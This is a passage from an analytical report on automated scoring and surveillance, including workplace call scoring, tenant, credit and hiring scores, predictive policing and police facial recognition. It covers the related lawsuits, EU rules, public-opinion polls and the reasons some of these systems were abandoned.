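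Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that handles wills and estates, began using AI to score customer calls in the late summer of 2026. According to bdnews24's *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, a system built on an OpenAI model assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers a pass or fail. The system scores calls handled by dozens of staff, many of whose callers have recently lost a relative, and the company uses it partly to increase sales. Workers called it "oppressive and dystopian". The Co-op said it did not recognise the criticism, and that the tool supported staff and did not make decisions.

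The report does not mention any inference about how employees feel, so this may not be emotion recognition, although the Co-op says the system helps to ensure "empathetic expert guidance". Checking whether an employee offered condolences means judging her words. Deciding from her voice whether she sounded sincere would come much closer to what the EU forbids, since the Commission treats an "angry attitude" as an emotion.

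Staff objections can stop this kind of monitoring. Meta paused its tracking of employees' keystrokes in summer 2026 after a backlash over privacy, according to the bdnews24 article. But Meta's engineers are expensive to replace and can find other jobs, while call-centre workers usually have less bargaining power. A different law gives some European workers stronger protection. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt a directive that bars delivery, taxi and other labour platforms from using automated systems to process any personal data about a worker's emotional state. The ban covers text as well as biometric data.

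### Cameras that watch motorists

Driver monitoring systems watch drivers for signs of drowsiness or distraction. Many film the face and measure the eyes, eyelids and head position, using methods similar to those of emotion recognition. European lawmakers have required these systems instead of restricting them. All new cars in the EU have had to warn drowsy drivers since July 2024 and distracted drivers since July 2026. Above 50 km/h, the distraction system must warn drivers who look down, for example at a phone, for about three and a half seconds.

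The driver-monitoring systems that the EU requires in cars fall outside its ban on emotion inference because most private cars are not workplaces and the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion. A system that tracks only the direction of someone's gaze infers no emotion, and the Commission takes a similar view of software that tracks students' eyes during online exams. The car rules also require the system to process its data inside the vehicle and delete it immediately, so the manufacturer cannot build up a record of the driver's habits.

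The position is less clear for lorries and delivery vans, which are workplaces. The Commission treats software that infers a student's attention as emotion recognition. If the same reasoning applied to drivers at work, a system that rated their attentiveness would need the safety exception, and employers could not use the ratings to decide bonuses. The exception would probably cover an alarm in the cab, but not a weekly ranking of drivers based on the same camera.

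In 2021 Amazon began putting AI cameras in its delivery contractors' vans, and Vice reported that drivers had to consent to the collection of biometric data or lose their jobs. Amazon said that accidents fell by 48% in a pilot, but it published too little detail for outsiders to judge how much of that was due to the cameras. Several US senators questioned the scheme, but Amazon kept the cameras. Their obvious safety purpose would probably also protect them under California's new law.

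The technology can be more intrusive than a camera. Wolters Kluwer describes a headband that reads workers' brain waves to detect microsleep, the very short lapses into sleep that tired people have. California's law bans collecting neural data, but its safety exception would allow the headband too.

### Workday and the rejected applicants

Companies that sell predictive scoring to private buyers have also kept most of their markets, although several have faced lawsuits. The claimants could not rely on due process, so they sued under discrimination, contract or data protection law.

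In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American company whose recruitment software many large employers use. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system since 2017 and every employer had turned him down, in one case at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday's software can compare the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and show the employer how well they match.

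Mobley argues that the software has a disparate impact, meaning it disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended that. Suppose the software recommends 100 of 1,000 applicants under 40 and 60 of 1,000 older applicants for similar jobs. An older applicant's chance is then 60% of a younger one's. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign in cases about race and sex. A court would then ask whether age itself or some legitimate factor explained the gap. A single applicant cannot calculate this ratio because only Workday and its customers have the data.

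Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because its software helped determine which applicants moved forward. Under that theory, an applicant may be able to sue a software vendor instead of each employer that uses its product. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over from across the country to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

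Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and there is no sign that employers have stopped using it. A win for Mobley might change how Workday tests its products without reducing the amount of scoring, because an employer with thousands of applications for one job would still need some way to sort them.

### A tenant score that ignored housing vouchers

Mary Louis, a Black security guard in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021. A company called SafeRent gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord decline her. The company did not explain the score in its 11-page report. Louis had a reference from a landlord she had rented from for 17 years, and a government housing voucher would have paid much of her rent.

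The lawsuit that Louis joined in 2022 claimed that the score relied heavily on credit history and unrelated debts and ignored the voucher. According to the claimants, vouchers covered about 73% of the rent on average. For a $2,000 flat, the tenant would owe about $540 a month and the public housing authority would pay $1,460. An old credit card debt might help predict whether a tenant will pay $2,000, but it is much less useful when the government guarantees most of the money. The claimants argued that this hurt Black and Hispanic applicants most, because they were more likely to have vouchers and low credit scores.

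SafeRent argued that it did not make the landlords' decisions, but in July 2023 the judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims on that ground. The company settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and the court approved the deal in November 2024. SafeRent agreed not to score voucher holders for five years unless independent fair housing experts had validated a new score for them.

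The settlement is a real but limited retreat. SafeRent can still score applicants without vouchers, and its competitors were not part of the agreement. A landlord can also read a voucher holder's credit report and refuse them for the same debts that would have lowered their score, so for some applicants the settlement may only have replaced the score with a landlord's own review of their records.

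### Predicting when a patient should leave care

A tool called nH Predict compares an older patient leaving hospital with a database of earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care in a nursing facility. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. UnitedHealth sells privately run plans under Medicare, the public health insurance program for people over 65. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days.

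The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They alleged that it used the tool's predictions to override doctors and that the tool had a 90% error rate, because patients won about nine in ten appeals against refusals. UnitedHealth said that nH Predict was only a guide and did not determine what the insurer would pay for. A similar suit against Humana, which also used the tool, followed in December.

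The 90% figure reveals little about the refusals that patients did not appeal, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. According to the lawsuit, only about 0.2% of patients did so. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those 180 refusals were wrong, but the error rate among the other 99,800 is unknown. The low appeal rate is more troubling than the high success rate, because an insurer that loses nearly every appeal still saves money if almost nobody appeals.

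A US Senate subcommittee provided better evidence of a change in practice in October 2024, when it reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise coincided with greater automation, but the report does not isolate the effect of nH Predict.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrode them. Breach-of-contract claims survived because the company's policy documents promised that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. Those claims do not depend on whether the predictions were accurate. A year earlier, federal officials had told insurers that an algorithm could assist a coverage decision but that they must consider each patient's circumstances. No insurer has announced that it stopped predicting length of care because of the lawsuits.

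### Credit scores after the SCHUFA ruling

Credit scoring is the oldest and most widespread of these private uses. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells it to banks, phone companies and landlords. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score, the company described its method only in broad outline and called the rest a trade secret.

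European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they seriously affect someone. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that the bank using its score made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the buyer "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Such scoring is then allowed only if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires it, or a national law with safeguards permits it. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no duty to.

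Lenders did not stop using scores, since a bank can comply by giving other information real weight or having a person review refusals. Instead, lenders and scoring companies have come under pressure to explain their scores. In February 2025, in an Austrian case, the same court held that people have a right to a clear explanation of how an automated credit assessment used their data. SCHUFA announced a simpler score based on 12 published criteria. People can work out why their new score is low, which may help them more than a ban on the old score would.

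### Scores for individual crime

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. According to the European Commission, the ban would cover a system that used age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status to look for future terrorists. It would probably also cover one that rated children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend had a high score.

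The word "solely" narrows the ban. The ban does not apply if the system supports a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Commission's examples of permitted uses include assessing prisoners for early release, so a European prison could use a score similar to COMPAS, subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The other information must meaningfully affect the assessment, since otherwise a police force could avoid the ban by adding one token fact. A bank may also profile customers to protect itself from fraud, provided it is not carrying out a police task. Forecasts about places are exempt unless a person's score depends on living in a high-scoring district.

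Britain, which is outside the EU, has been researching a kind of prediction that would test these limits. In April 2025 Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study originally called the "homicide prediction project". The study used records from several agencies, including Greater Manchester Police, to look for ways to identify people at risk of committing murder. Statewatch said the data covered between 100,000 and 500,000 people and included information on mental health, addiction and self-harm. The ministry replied that it used only data on people with at least one conviction and that the project was for research.

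Predicting murder is difficult because it is so rare. Suppose 100,000 people have convictions and 50 of them will kill someone in the next few years. A model that found 40 of those 50 and wrongly flagged 2% of everyone else would produce 1,999 false alarms, so only one flag in 51 would be right. A probation officer could still use the list to offer help, but if everyone on it were detained, about 98% of them would be people who would not have killed anyone in that period.

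The murder project grew out of existing risk scoring. Prisons and probation services in England and Wales have used an assessment called OASys since the early 2000s to estimate whether someone will reoffend, and officials hoped more data would improve such assessments. OASys remains in use despite criticism of the project. In the EU, the project's legality would depend on how people used the result. It would probably be legal if it supported an officer's assessment of someone's actual offences, and illegal if it produced a list of suspects from health records and background alone.

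### Displacement and growth

Job interviews show displacement most clearly, because automated scoring moved from applicants' faces to their words. Call-centre scoring did not arise as a substitute for facial analysis, since Wired reported in March 2018 on software that monitored moods in call centres, two years before HireVue dropped facial analysis. Call-centre scoring mainly took over work that supervisors used to do, and cheaper AI has let employers extend it to every call. The EU ban could still cause displacement, because it gives vendors a good reason to replace voice analysis with transcript analysis.

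Driver monitoring has grown with official support. The driver may find the system annoying but is also the first to benefit if it works, and a false alarm in a private car does very little harm. That changes when an employer receives the data.

Tenant, credit and recruitment scoring were established businesses before the campaigns against facial and emotion recognition began, and they drew criticism but no comparable protests. Applicants learn of refusals privately, often without any mention of the score, so the people affected rarely find one another before a lawyer contacts them. Their lawsuits have been slow, and the remedies cover particular groups or kinds of explanation. Of the private companies discussed here, only SafeRent promised to stop scoring a whole class of people, and that promise expires in 2029.

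## What the public said and whether it mattered, 2019 to 2026

Landlords, lenders and recruiters who score people have met fewer protests than police who use cameras, although Americans have told pollsters that they like the scores less than the cameras. In May and June 2018, the Pew Research Center asked 4,594 American adults about four kinds of scoring software, and most called each kind unacceptable. The figures were 68% for a score that decides which shoppers get special offers, 67% for software that scores recorded job interviews, 57% for automatic screening of CVs, and 56% for risk scores in parole decisions. Of these uses, only the analysis of faces in interviews has since declined much.

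People use "public opinion" to mean answers to pollsters, salience (how much people know or care about a subject when nobody is asking), or protest, in which organised opponents march, lobby councillors or file complaints. The three can conflict. Suppose 70% of a city's residents would tell a pollster they dislike honesty scores for tenants, but only 2% have thought about the scores in the past year. If thirty landlords who like the scores attend every council meeting, councillors could easily conclude that the city approves.

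### Most people accept police facial recognition

The Home Office commissioned the strongest British survey, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). From 6 to 24 January 2025, 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales answered online. The researchers picked them at random from a large panel, and 40% of those invited took part. In response to a neutral question about police use of the technology, 64% supported it and 11% opposed it. After weighting, the effective sample size was about 2,700, which gives a margin of error of roughly two points. These methods make the result worth taking seriously, even though the Home Office wanted police to use the technology more.

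Other polls with different sponsors and questions mostly agree:

| Fieldwork | Pollster or sponsor | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Pew | 4,272 US adults | Do you trust police to use it responsibly? | 56% yes |
| 2019 | Ada Lovelace Institute | UK adults | Do you support it in day-to-day policing, with safeguards? | 49% yes |
| November 2021 | Pew | 10,260 US adults | Is wide police use good or bad for society? | 46% good, 27% bad |
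| January 2025 | Home Office | 3,920 people in England and Wales | Do you support or oppose police use? | 64% support, 11% oppose |
| 2026 | Opinium | Londoners | Do you support any police use? | 70% yes |

The most recent of these polls is American. Morning Consult (2025) questioned 2,202 registered voters from 29 to 31 August 2025. Approval was highest for government uses of facial recognition, while only 37% approved of social media companies using it. Pew found a similar gap in 2019, when 36% trusted technology companies with it and 18% trusted advertisers, as reported in Biometric Update's *Majority of U.S. adults support police facial biometrics use*. Next TV's *Majority OK With Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* gives the dates and size of the first Pew poll, and Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* summarises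 the 2019 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI.

Support for police facial recognition depends heavily on trust in the police. In the Home Office survey, 81% of those who trusted the police completely supported it, compared with 30% of those who did not trust them at all. Even in that group, only 39% were opposed.

National figures also hide the views of the people whom the software is more likely to misidentify. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents published in March 2025, 39% of the public were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*. In the same survey, 91% of the public saw benefits in the technology, so at least 30% must have both seen benefits and been concerned. Supporters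 and opponents could therefore both cite the survey accurately.

In the Home Office survey, 14% strongly supported police use of facial recognition and 4% strongly opposed it, so more than four in five had no strong view. Only a quarter had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police using the technology. In Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, a later poll for the Daily Mail, 52% had heard a great deal or a fair amount. Publicity about the camera vans may explain part of that increase, though the pollsters used different samples.

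### Naming a crime, a place or a wrongful arrest

The Home Office researchers described several uses of the technology and asked how often each was acceptable. The answers moved a long way with the details:

| Use described | Always or usually acceptable | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching stored photographs for a suspect | 81% | 16% | 1% |
| Live cameras in a high-crime area | 79% | 15% | 3% |
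| Live cameras looking for vulnerable people | 65% | 26% | 5% |
| Live cameras looking for suspects | 59% | 29% | 8% |
| An officer's phone app | 50% | 34% | 11% |
| Live cameras in a low-crime area | 36% | 45% | 15% |

Some figures in the first column are sums of rounded numbers, so they could be off by a percentage point. The report's headline figure of 88% acceptance for live cameras that look for suspects combines the first two columns, so it includes people who accept them only sometimes. A headline figure of 59%, which leaves those people out, would have been equally accurate.

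Public acceptance depended as much on place as on crime levels. Live cameras were acceptable to 81% at airports, 61% in shopping centres and high streets, and 37% on residential streets. Most opponents made exceptions when asked about specific crimes. Of the 306 people who had said that police should never use live cameras to find suspects, 54% then accepted them for murder cases, and 30% still rejected them for every offence on the list.

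Similar effects appear in older polls. The 2019 Ada Lovelace survey found about 70% support for facial recognition in criminal investigations but 49% for "day to day policing", even with safeguards. In Pew's 2021 survey, about six in ten respondents accepted police scanning crowds at large venues or protests, but 68% rejected scanning people as they walked down the street, according to Perala (2022). The Metropolitan Police uses vans to scan people on the street.

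Pollsters can also change people's answers by mentioning a downside. A survey by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually argues against strict technology regulation, found that 26% of Americans wanted the government to strictly limit facial recognition. The figure fell to 18% when the question added that public safety would suffer, as reported in SDM's *Few Americans Want Strict Limits on Facial Recognition Technology*.

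Mentioning wrongful arrest probably has the opposite effect. When the Home Office offered a list of possible concerns, 49% chose the false identification of suspects. In the 2026 Opinium poll described in Jaffer's *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (2026), two-thirds of Londoners worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people. Half saw a risk of racial bias, while 20% in the Home Office survey were concerned that the technology could be biased. Londoners may worry more because they live with most of the cameras. The poll's sponsor, Face Int, also had an interest in the result because it sells what it calls "privacy-first" face verification.

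More than half of those Londoners would accept police facial recognition only with a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. The rail police's trial would have struggled to show a clear benefit. It had produced no confirmed match in six months, according to Jaffer, but it continued.

### Hiring and scoring are less popular and less visible

In December 2022, Pew asked about hiring again in a survey of 11,004 American adults. It found that 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision and 7% favoured it. Similarly, 70% opposed employers using AI to analyse workers' facial expressions and 9% favoured it. Fewer people objected to AI reviewing job applications, with 41% against and 28% in favour. The question on facial expressions was about existing employees, so it fits call-centre products better than HireVue's interviews, and HireVue had dropped facial analysis almost three years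 before the survey.

The 2018 poll is more useful for explaining HireVue's decision, because it came 21 months before the decision and described very similar software. Both polls found that people disliked the analysis of interviews or faces more than the screening of applications, and recruiters' switch from scoring faces to scoring words was consistent with that preference. Public opinion may have influenced which part of the product HireVue dropped, but it did not end automated scoring, which a majority also found unacceptable.

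There is less evidence on predictive policing. In an online experiment reported in *Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021), people found the same policing decision less fair and less appropriate when an algorithm made it than when an officer did. But those who read about a successful use of an algorithm became more willing to accept police algorithms in general, because they trusted the decision more. This suggests that initial dislike can fade if the software seems to work. Few residents would have had a chance to react to PredPol either way, since it produced maps for officers and never contacted the people in the areas they marked.

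Few people had heard of welfare scoring. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that in a 2025 British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 90% of people had heard of facial recognition in policing, but only 18% had heard of AI in assessing welfare benefits. A welfare agency could therefore run a faulty system for years without it becoming an election issue, which helps explain why claimants needed the courts.

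### Who answered the government's consultation

The Home Office consultation on facial recognition drew 1,261 completed online forms and 588 emails, fewer than one response for every 25,000 adults in England and Wales. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) gives the totals and notes that the ministry did not treat the responses as representative. In the Opinium poll, 72% of Londoners wanted the public to have a say in how police use the technology, but answering a pollster is much easier than completing the consultation's 17 questions.

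People who respond to a consultation are self-selected. Liberty's *Facial recognition* urged anyone with a view to take part, and *Consultation on facial recognition cameras* (2025), by the local peace group Salisbury CND, called for a halt to the rollout on the day the consultation opened. Supporters also took part, including the technology trade association techUK.

Self-selection can reverse a result. The Home Office's representative figures were 64% in favour and 11% against. If opponents were ten times as likely as supporters to fill in a form, 110 opponents would respond for every 64 supporters, and 63% of those forms would oppose a technology that most people support. Collecting a hundred times as many forms would not correct this if the same kinds of people sent them.

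| | Consultation | Home Office survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Anyone who chose to | A random sample from a panel |
| Responses | 1,849 | 3,920 |
| Good for | Arguments, objections, detail on safeguards | Estimating how common a view is |
| Main weakness | Motivated people are over-represented | Many answers from people who know little about the subject |

The government's summary blurred the difference between the representative survey and the consultation responses, which the Home Office itself considered unrepresentative. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2026) drew on both, along with meetings with under-represented groups, and concluded that the public supported having a specific law, though views differed on what it should contain. The Home Office's press release that day went further, saying the consultation had highlighted "strong support"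 for the technology's use. The survey is reasonable evidence for that claim, but the consultation responses are not.

### Whether opinion matched what happened

If majority opinion decided these disputes, unpopular uses should have ended and popular ones should have survived. The record is mixed:

| Use | Stated opinion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring faces in job interviews | Most Americans opposed | HireVue stopped in 2020 |
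| Screening CVs by software | Most Americans opposed | Continued |
| Risk scores in criminal justice | Most Americans opposed their use for parole | Continued |
| Police facial recognition, United States | Most accepted | Three large vendors and some cities stopped; most police continued |
| Police facial recognition, Britain | Most supported | A court halted one force's cameras; use then grew |

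Both uses that the public accepted have survived, but so have two of the three it opposed. Majority support may therefore protect a use more reliably than majority opposition ends one, though five cases are too few to establish a rule.

The timing gives little sign that a change in public opinion caused the retreats from facial recognition. San Francisco's supervisors first approved their ban on 14 May 2019, and Pew's poll of 3 to 17 June still found majority acceptance nationally. Three companies limited their sales a year later, but in November 2021 more Americans still thought police use was good for society than thought it was bad. The questions in 2019 and 2021 differed, so the polls don't rule out a temporary fall in support during the 2020 protests. In Britain, South Wales Police stopped using live facial recognition cameras in 2020 because of a court judgment, and support did not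 clearly rise before use grew in the following years. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, advises caution in comparing its survey with a 2019 survey because the methods differ.

One poll result did precede a retreat by companies. In 2019, 50% of British respondents supported companies voluntarily pausing sales of facial recognition to police, about nine months before Amazon and Microsoft limited theirs. But a British poll is unlikely to have prompted these American decisions.

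Young adults, Black and Hispanic adults, and Democrats were less accepting of police use of facial recognition than other Americans, according to Route Fifty's *More than Half of Americans Trust Law Enforcement to Use Facial Recognition* (2019). San Francisco, Oakland and Boston are heavily Democratic, so their councillors may have been closer to their voters' views than the national polls suggest.

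Opinion probably had more influence on the conditions of use. In the 2025 Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022. The law that British ministers promised in November 2026, with a watchdog and tests for bias, would combine wider police use with more rules, which is roughly what the surveys favour.

### Campaigners, reporters and officials

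A rival explanation is that the backlash succeeded mostly because of a few organised people. Opponents of facial recognition knew they were in a minority. After Pew's 2019 poll, Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future said surveillance was "always an uphill battle" because public safety arguments easily convince people. Campaigners still won bans in several cities by persuading a small number of councillors. HireVue faced a complaint from a single campaign group and a run of hostile articles, but there is no record of a mass boycott by applicants. In Los Angeles, the people who pressed the police commissioners were graduate students and members of a local coalition.

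In Britain, officials seem to have mattered more than campaigners or the public. When the consultation opened, the Home Office already wanted police to use facial recognition on a "significantly greater scale", according to The Record's *British officials seek to expand facial recognition technology use*. The home secretary announced a national expansion on 26 January 2026, 17 days before the consultation closed, and Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to the timing. Garbett predicted that cameras would come "whether you like it or not". The responses cannot have caused that decision, but they may have shaped the plan announced in November. For example, the legal charity JUSTICE (2026) asked for the law to cover all public bodies engaged in law enforcement, not only police, and the plan does include other public bodies.

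The British case is also evidence against a simple version of the rival view. Police use of facial recognition grew even though Liberty and Big Brother Watch, both experienced and well-known organisations, fought it for years and Liberty supported the one successful lawsuit. Organised opponents did better where the officials or companies they faced had little use for the technology, as in San Francisco.

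Weak public feeling helps explain how a council could ban facial recognition and a government could expand it. If four in five people have no strong view, neither will lose many votes. The outcome then depends largely on who is in office and who turns up to argue. England's 2020 exam grades were an exception because hundreds of thousands of families cared at once.

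## Which explanation fits all three markets

If most people have no strong view of these systems, something else must determine which ones last. Two studies have looked for patterns in why governments and companies abandoned them. Comparing pairs of similar uses, one that ended and one that survived, can test those patterns.

### Two studies of abandoned systems

The 61 cancelled or paused government systems that Redden and colleagues found in 2020 came from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. One system could count under several reasons, of which the most common were:

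| Reason | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials doubted that it was effective | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action, including nine city council bans | 19 | 31% |

Half of the 61 systems were already in use when officials stopped them. Critical press coverage contributed to 17 of those decisions, and a government review or legal challenge led to 18. Officials could act more quietly before adopting a system. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested a crime forecasting program called PRECOBS for four years, invited an independent review and decided not to adopt the program.

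The list covers only public systems that officials stopped, which limits what the figures can prove. Eight of the ten lawsuits succeeded, but the list could not include a suit that failed and left the system running, like Eric Loomis's challenge to COMPAS. The 51% figure has the same weakness. If officials also doubted half of the systems they kept, their doubts don't explain which systems survived.

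Johnson and colleagues included failed campaigns. They followed 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended in abandonment, and identified six phases that can repeat or overlap:

- Discovery: the public learns that the system exists or does harm.
- Diagnosis: critics gather evidence, for example by testing the system or requesting records.
- Dissemination: critics publicise what they have found.
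- Dialogue: the owner responds, sometimes by denying the problem.
- Decision: the owner, a court or lawmakers keep, repair or end the system.
- Death: the owner moves to something else, and people harmed by past decisions seek redress.

Pittsburgh's crime forecasts followed most of this course. The city and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began a pilot in February 2017 without telling residents, who could not learn of it until a research paper appeared in October 2018. Students requested records, and in June 2020 they collected about 3,600 signatures against the forecasts. The city said the pilot had ended, and in September the council banned predictive policing.

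Johnson and colleagues also compared algorithms that fell within days with others that lasted for years, and found seven factors that mattered:

- Users or subjects: products that people choose to use fell faster than systems that organisations use on people who may be unaware of them.
- Value proposition: critics could sometimes defeat a system by attacking its stated purpose, such as cutting care budgets.
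- Dependencies: owners gave up stand-alone products more easily than systems on which other work relied.
- Public notice: early notice let critics act before a system did harm.
- Access: outsiders could build a stronger case if they could test the system.
- Visibility: owners responded sooner to criticism that spread widely.
- Regulation: passing a new ban took less time than suing under an old law.

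Two of their cases show how much the first factor can matter. An American eating disorder charity shut down its chatbot, Tessa, two days after a user's screenshots of harmful advice went viral. Claimants in Jordan could not simply stop using an algorithm that allocates cash benefits, and it was still in use when the study came out in 2024, more than two years after Human Rights Watch began investigating it.

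The seven factors don't include whether the buyer found the system useful, although doubts about effectiveness topped the other list. This is partly because Johnson and colleagues studied only systems that people wanted to end over harm. They would not have included a police department that let a contract lapse just because the system was useless.

The figure of 24 out of 40 does not mean that most campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose cases with plenty of public documents, searched mainly in English, and counted PredPol as abandoned if even one police department had dropped it. Chappidi and Singh found abandonment in 91 of the 2,109 entries in their incident database, or about 4%, though many of those incidents may never have prompted a campaign. They also excluded HireVue, because it removed one feature and kept its screening product.

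The 40 campaigns include 11 against facial recognition and three against predictive policing, but none against emotion recognition. The list of 61 covers only governments, so it leaves out HireVue too. Neither study can therefore explain all three markets.

### Three pairs of similar uses

New Orleans offers the closest comparison between crime prediction and facial recognition. In December 2020 its council banned both in one ordinance, along with two other surveillance tools, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. In February 2022 councillor Eugene Green proposed allowing all four again. He withdrew the bill and returned in July with a narrower one, which passed. It let police request facial recognition searches but kept the ban on predictive policing, according to Myers' *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing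 earlier ban*.

The city, voters, council and original ban were the same for both tools, so none of them can explain why only one returned. The city had 145 murders in six months, and the police had called facial recognition vital for solving murders. But a sergeant could not tell the council how often officers had used it before the ban or what the results were. Green may have dropped prediction because the police wanted it less or because keeping it would have lost votes, but Myers gives no reason.

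New Orleans police were confident in facial recognition, but they used it 13 times from October 2022 to July 2023 and made no arrests as a result, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that the police superintendent still asked the city council for looser rules that year, and that the council postponed a decision on live scanning in September.

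The second pair is face scoring in video interviews, which HireVue gave up, and mood scoring in call centres, which has continued. Both let an employer judge someone from a recorded conversation. HireVue went on analysing applicants' intonation, as EPIC pointed out, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The company dropped only the scoring of faces, which were the subject of both Barrett and colleagues' review and the hostile headlines.

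The buyers also had different things to lose. HireVue's customers lost little when it dropped facial analysis because, according to Zuloaga, the analysis no longer added much to the forecasts. Call-centre software saves supervisors work even if it judges mood poorly.

The third comparison concerns what vendors could do about criticism. A company accused of racial bias in face matching can test its software on photographs of people whose identity it knows, count the false matches for each group, retrain the software or change the threshold, and count again. By 2019, NIST had found no detectable gap between groups in some search algorithms from Idemia and NEC.

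A company accused of misreading emotions has nothing comparable to test its software against. Suppose observers label 1,000 faces angry, and the software agrees with them on 950. If only 300 of the people were angry, at least 650 of the software's labels are wrong, and more training on the observers' labels would not reveal the errors. Microsoft withdrew its emotion labels in 2022 but kept the rest of its face software, as this difference would predict. Amazon did the opposite, stopping police use of its face matching while keeping its emotion labels.

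Better matching does not settle every complaint about bias either. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Essex Police paused live facial recognition in March 2026 after a study it had commissioned. With a threshold strict enough to prevent false matches of Black people, the software missed wanted people of other races more often than it missed wanted Black people. For example, if 100 wanted Black people and 100 other wanted people walked past, the cameras might find 90 of the first group and 75 of the second. Police would stop nobody by mistake, but a Black suspect would be more likely to be caught. The force could at least measure this difference, whereas a call centre cannot do the same for software that detects mood.

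### Explanations that rely on outside pressure

Scientific critique would explain the outcomes if researchers had discredited the uses that ended more thoroughly than those that survived, and if buyers drop what researchers discredit. This fits the difference between face matching and emotion recognition. It does not fit New Orleans, because critics had accused both police tools of racial bias. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), an article on regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers promise, reports that some campaigners against predictive policing have only recently shifted their emphasis from bias to ineffectiveness. Many departments had already stopped using it by then. The article adds that few critics call crime prediction invalid in principle, whereas that is close to the main objection to emotion recognition.

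One explanation is that the uses that ended had lost in court, where judges can force a buyer to stop. None of the three pairs supports this. Facial recognition has faced more lawsuits than crime forecasting or face scoring in interviews, yet police still use it under new rules. Litigation does explain the end of Robodebt and SyRI, which were among the largest retreats in predictive scoring. In both cases, judges objected to the basis of the whole scheme.

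Public opinion would explain all three markets if the public disliked the abandoned uses more than the others, and if buyers or politicians followed its wishes. Jorgensen and colleagues tested something close to the first condition by asking the same people about several police tools. At their workshop, 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics rated 13 uses of AI in small groups. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on racial disparities, so the participants do not represent the public.

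All four groups that rated risk scores for individuals called them unacceptable. The three that rated live facial recognition considered it a medium risk, acceptable for serious crimes with checks on bias and on who is on the watchlist. Three groups also rated crime hotspot maps a medium risk. Yet police departments have mostly dropped such maps, while British prisons and probation services still use OASys, one of the individual risk scores the participants discussed. For hotspot maps and individual scores, the outcomes were the opposite of what the ratings would suggest.

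Regulation can explain the end of a use only if the ban came first. Santa Cruz banned crime prediction three years after its police had stopped using it. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, stopped using facial recognition in more than 200 shops after a Reuters investigation in 2020. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission banned it from using the technology for five years. Both bans made a return harder, but a council can easily lift a ban when police want the tool, as happened in New Orleans.

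Rules can also weaken before becoming law, as they did in New Orleans. The council meant to require a judge's approval for each search, but dropped this because the judges said they did not know enough about the technology, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

### Explanations that rely on the product

The argument from visible benefit is that buyers keep what they can show to be working, and that they could point to results from the systems they kept but not from those they dropped. An arrest can be tied to a named person and a specific crime, but a burglary that a patrol prevented leaves no record, so departments would have had little to show even for an effective forecast. The Markup's *Crime prediction software promised to be free of biases* (2021) reports that the few departments that told reporters whether PredPol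 had led to stops or arrests either could not recall any or said there were none. Five of the nine departments on NACDL's list gave lack of value as a reason for leaving.

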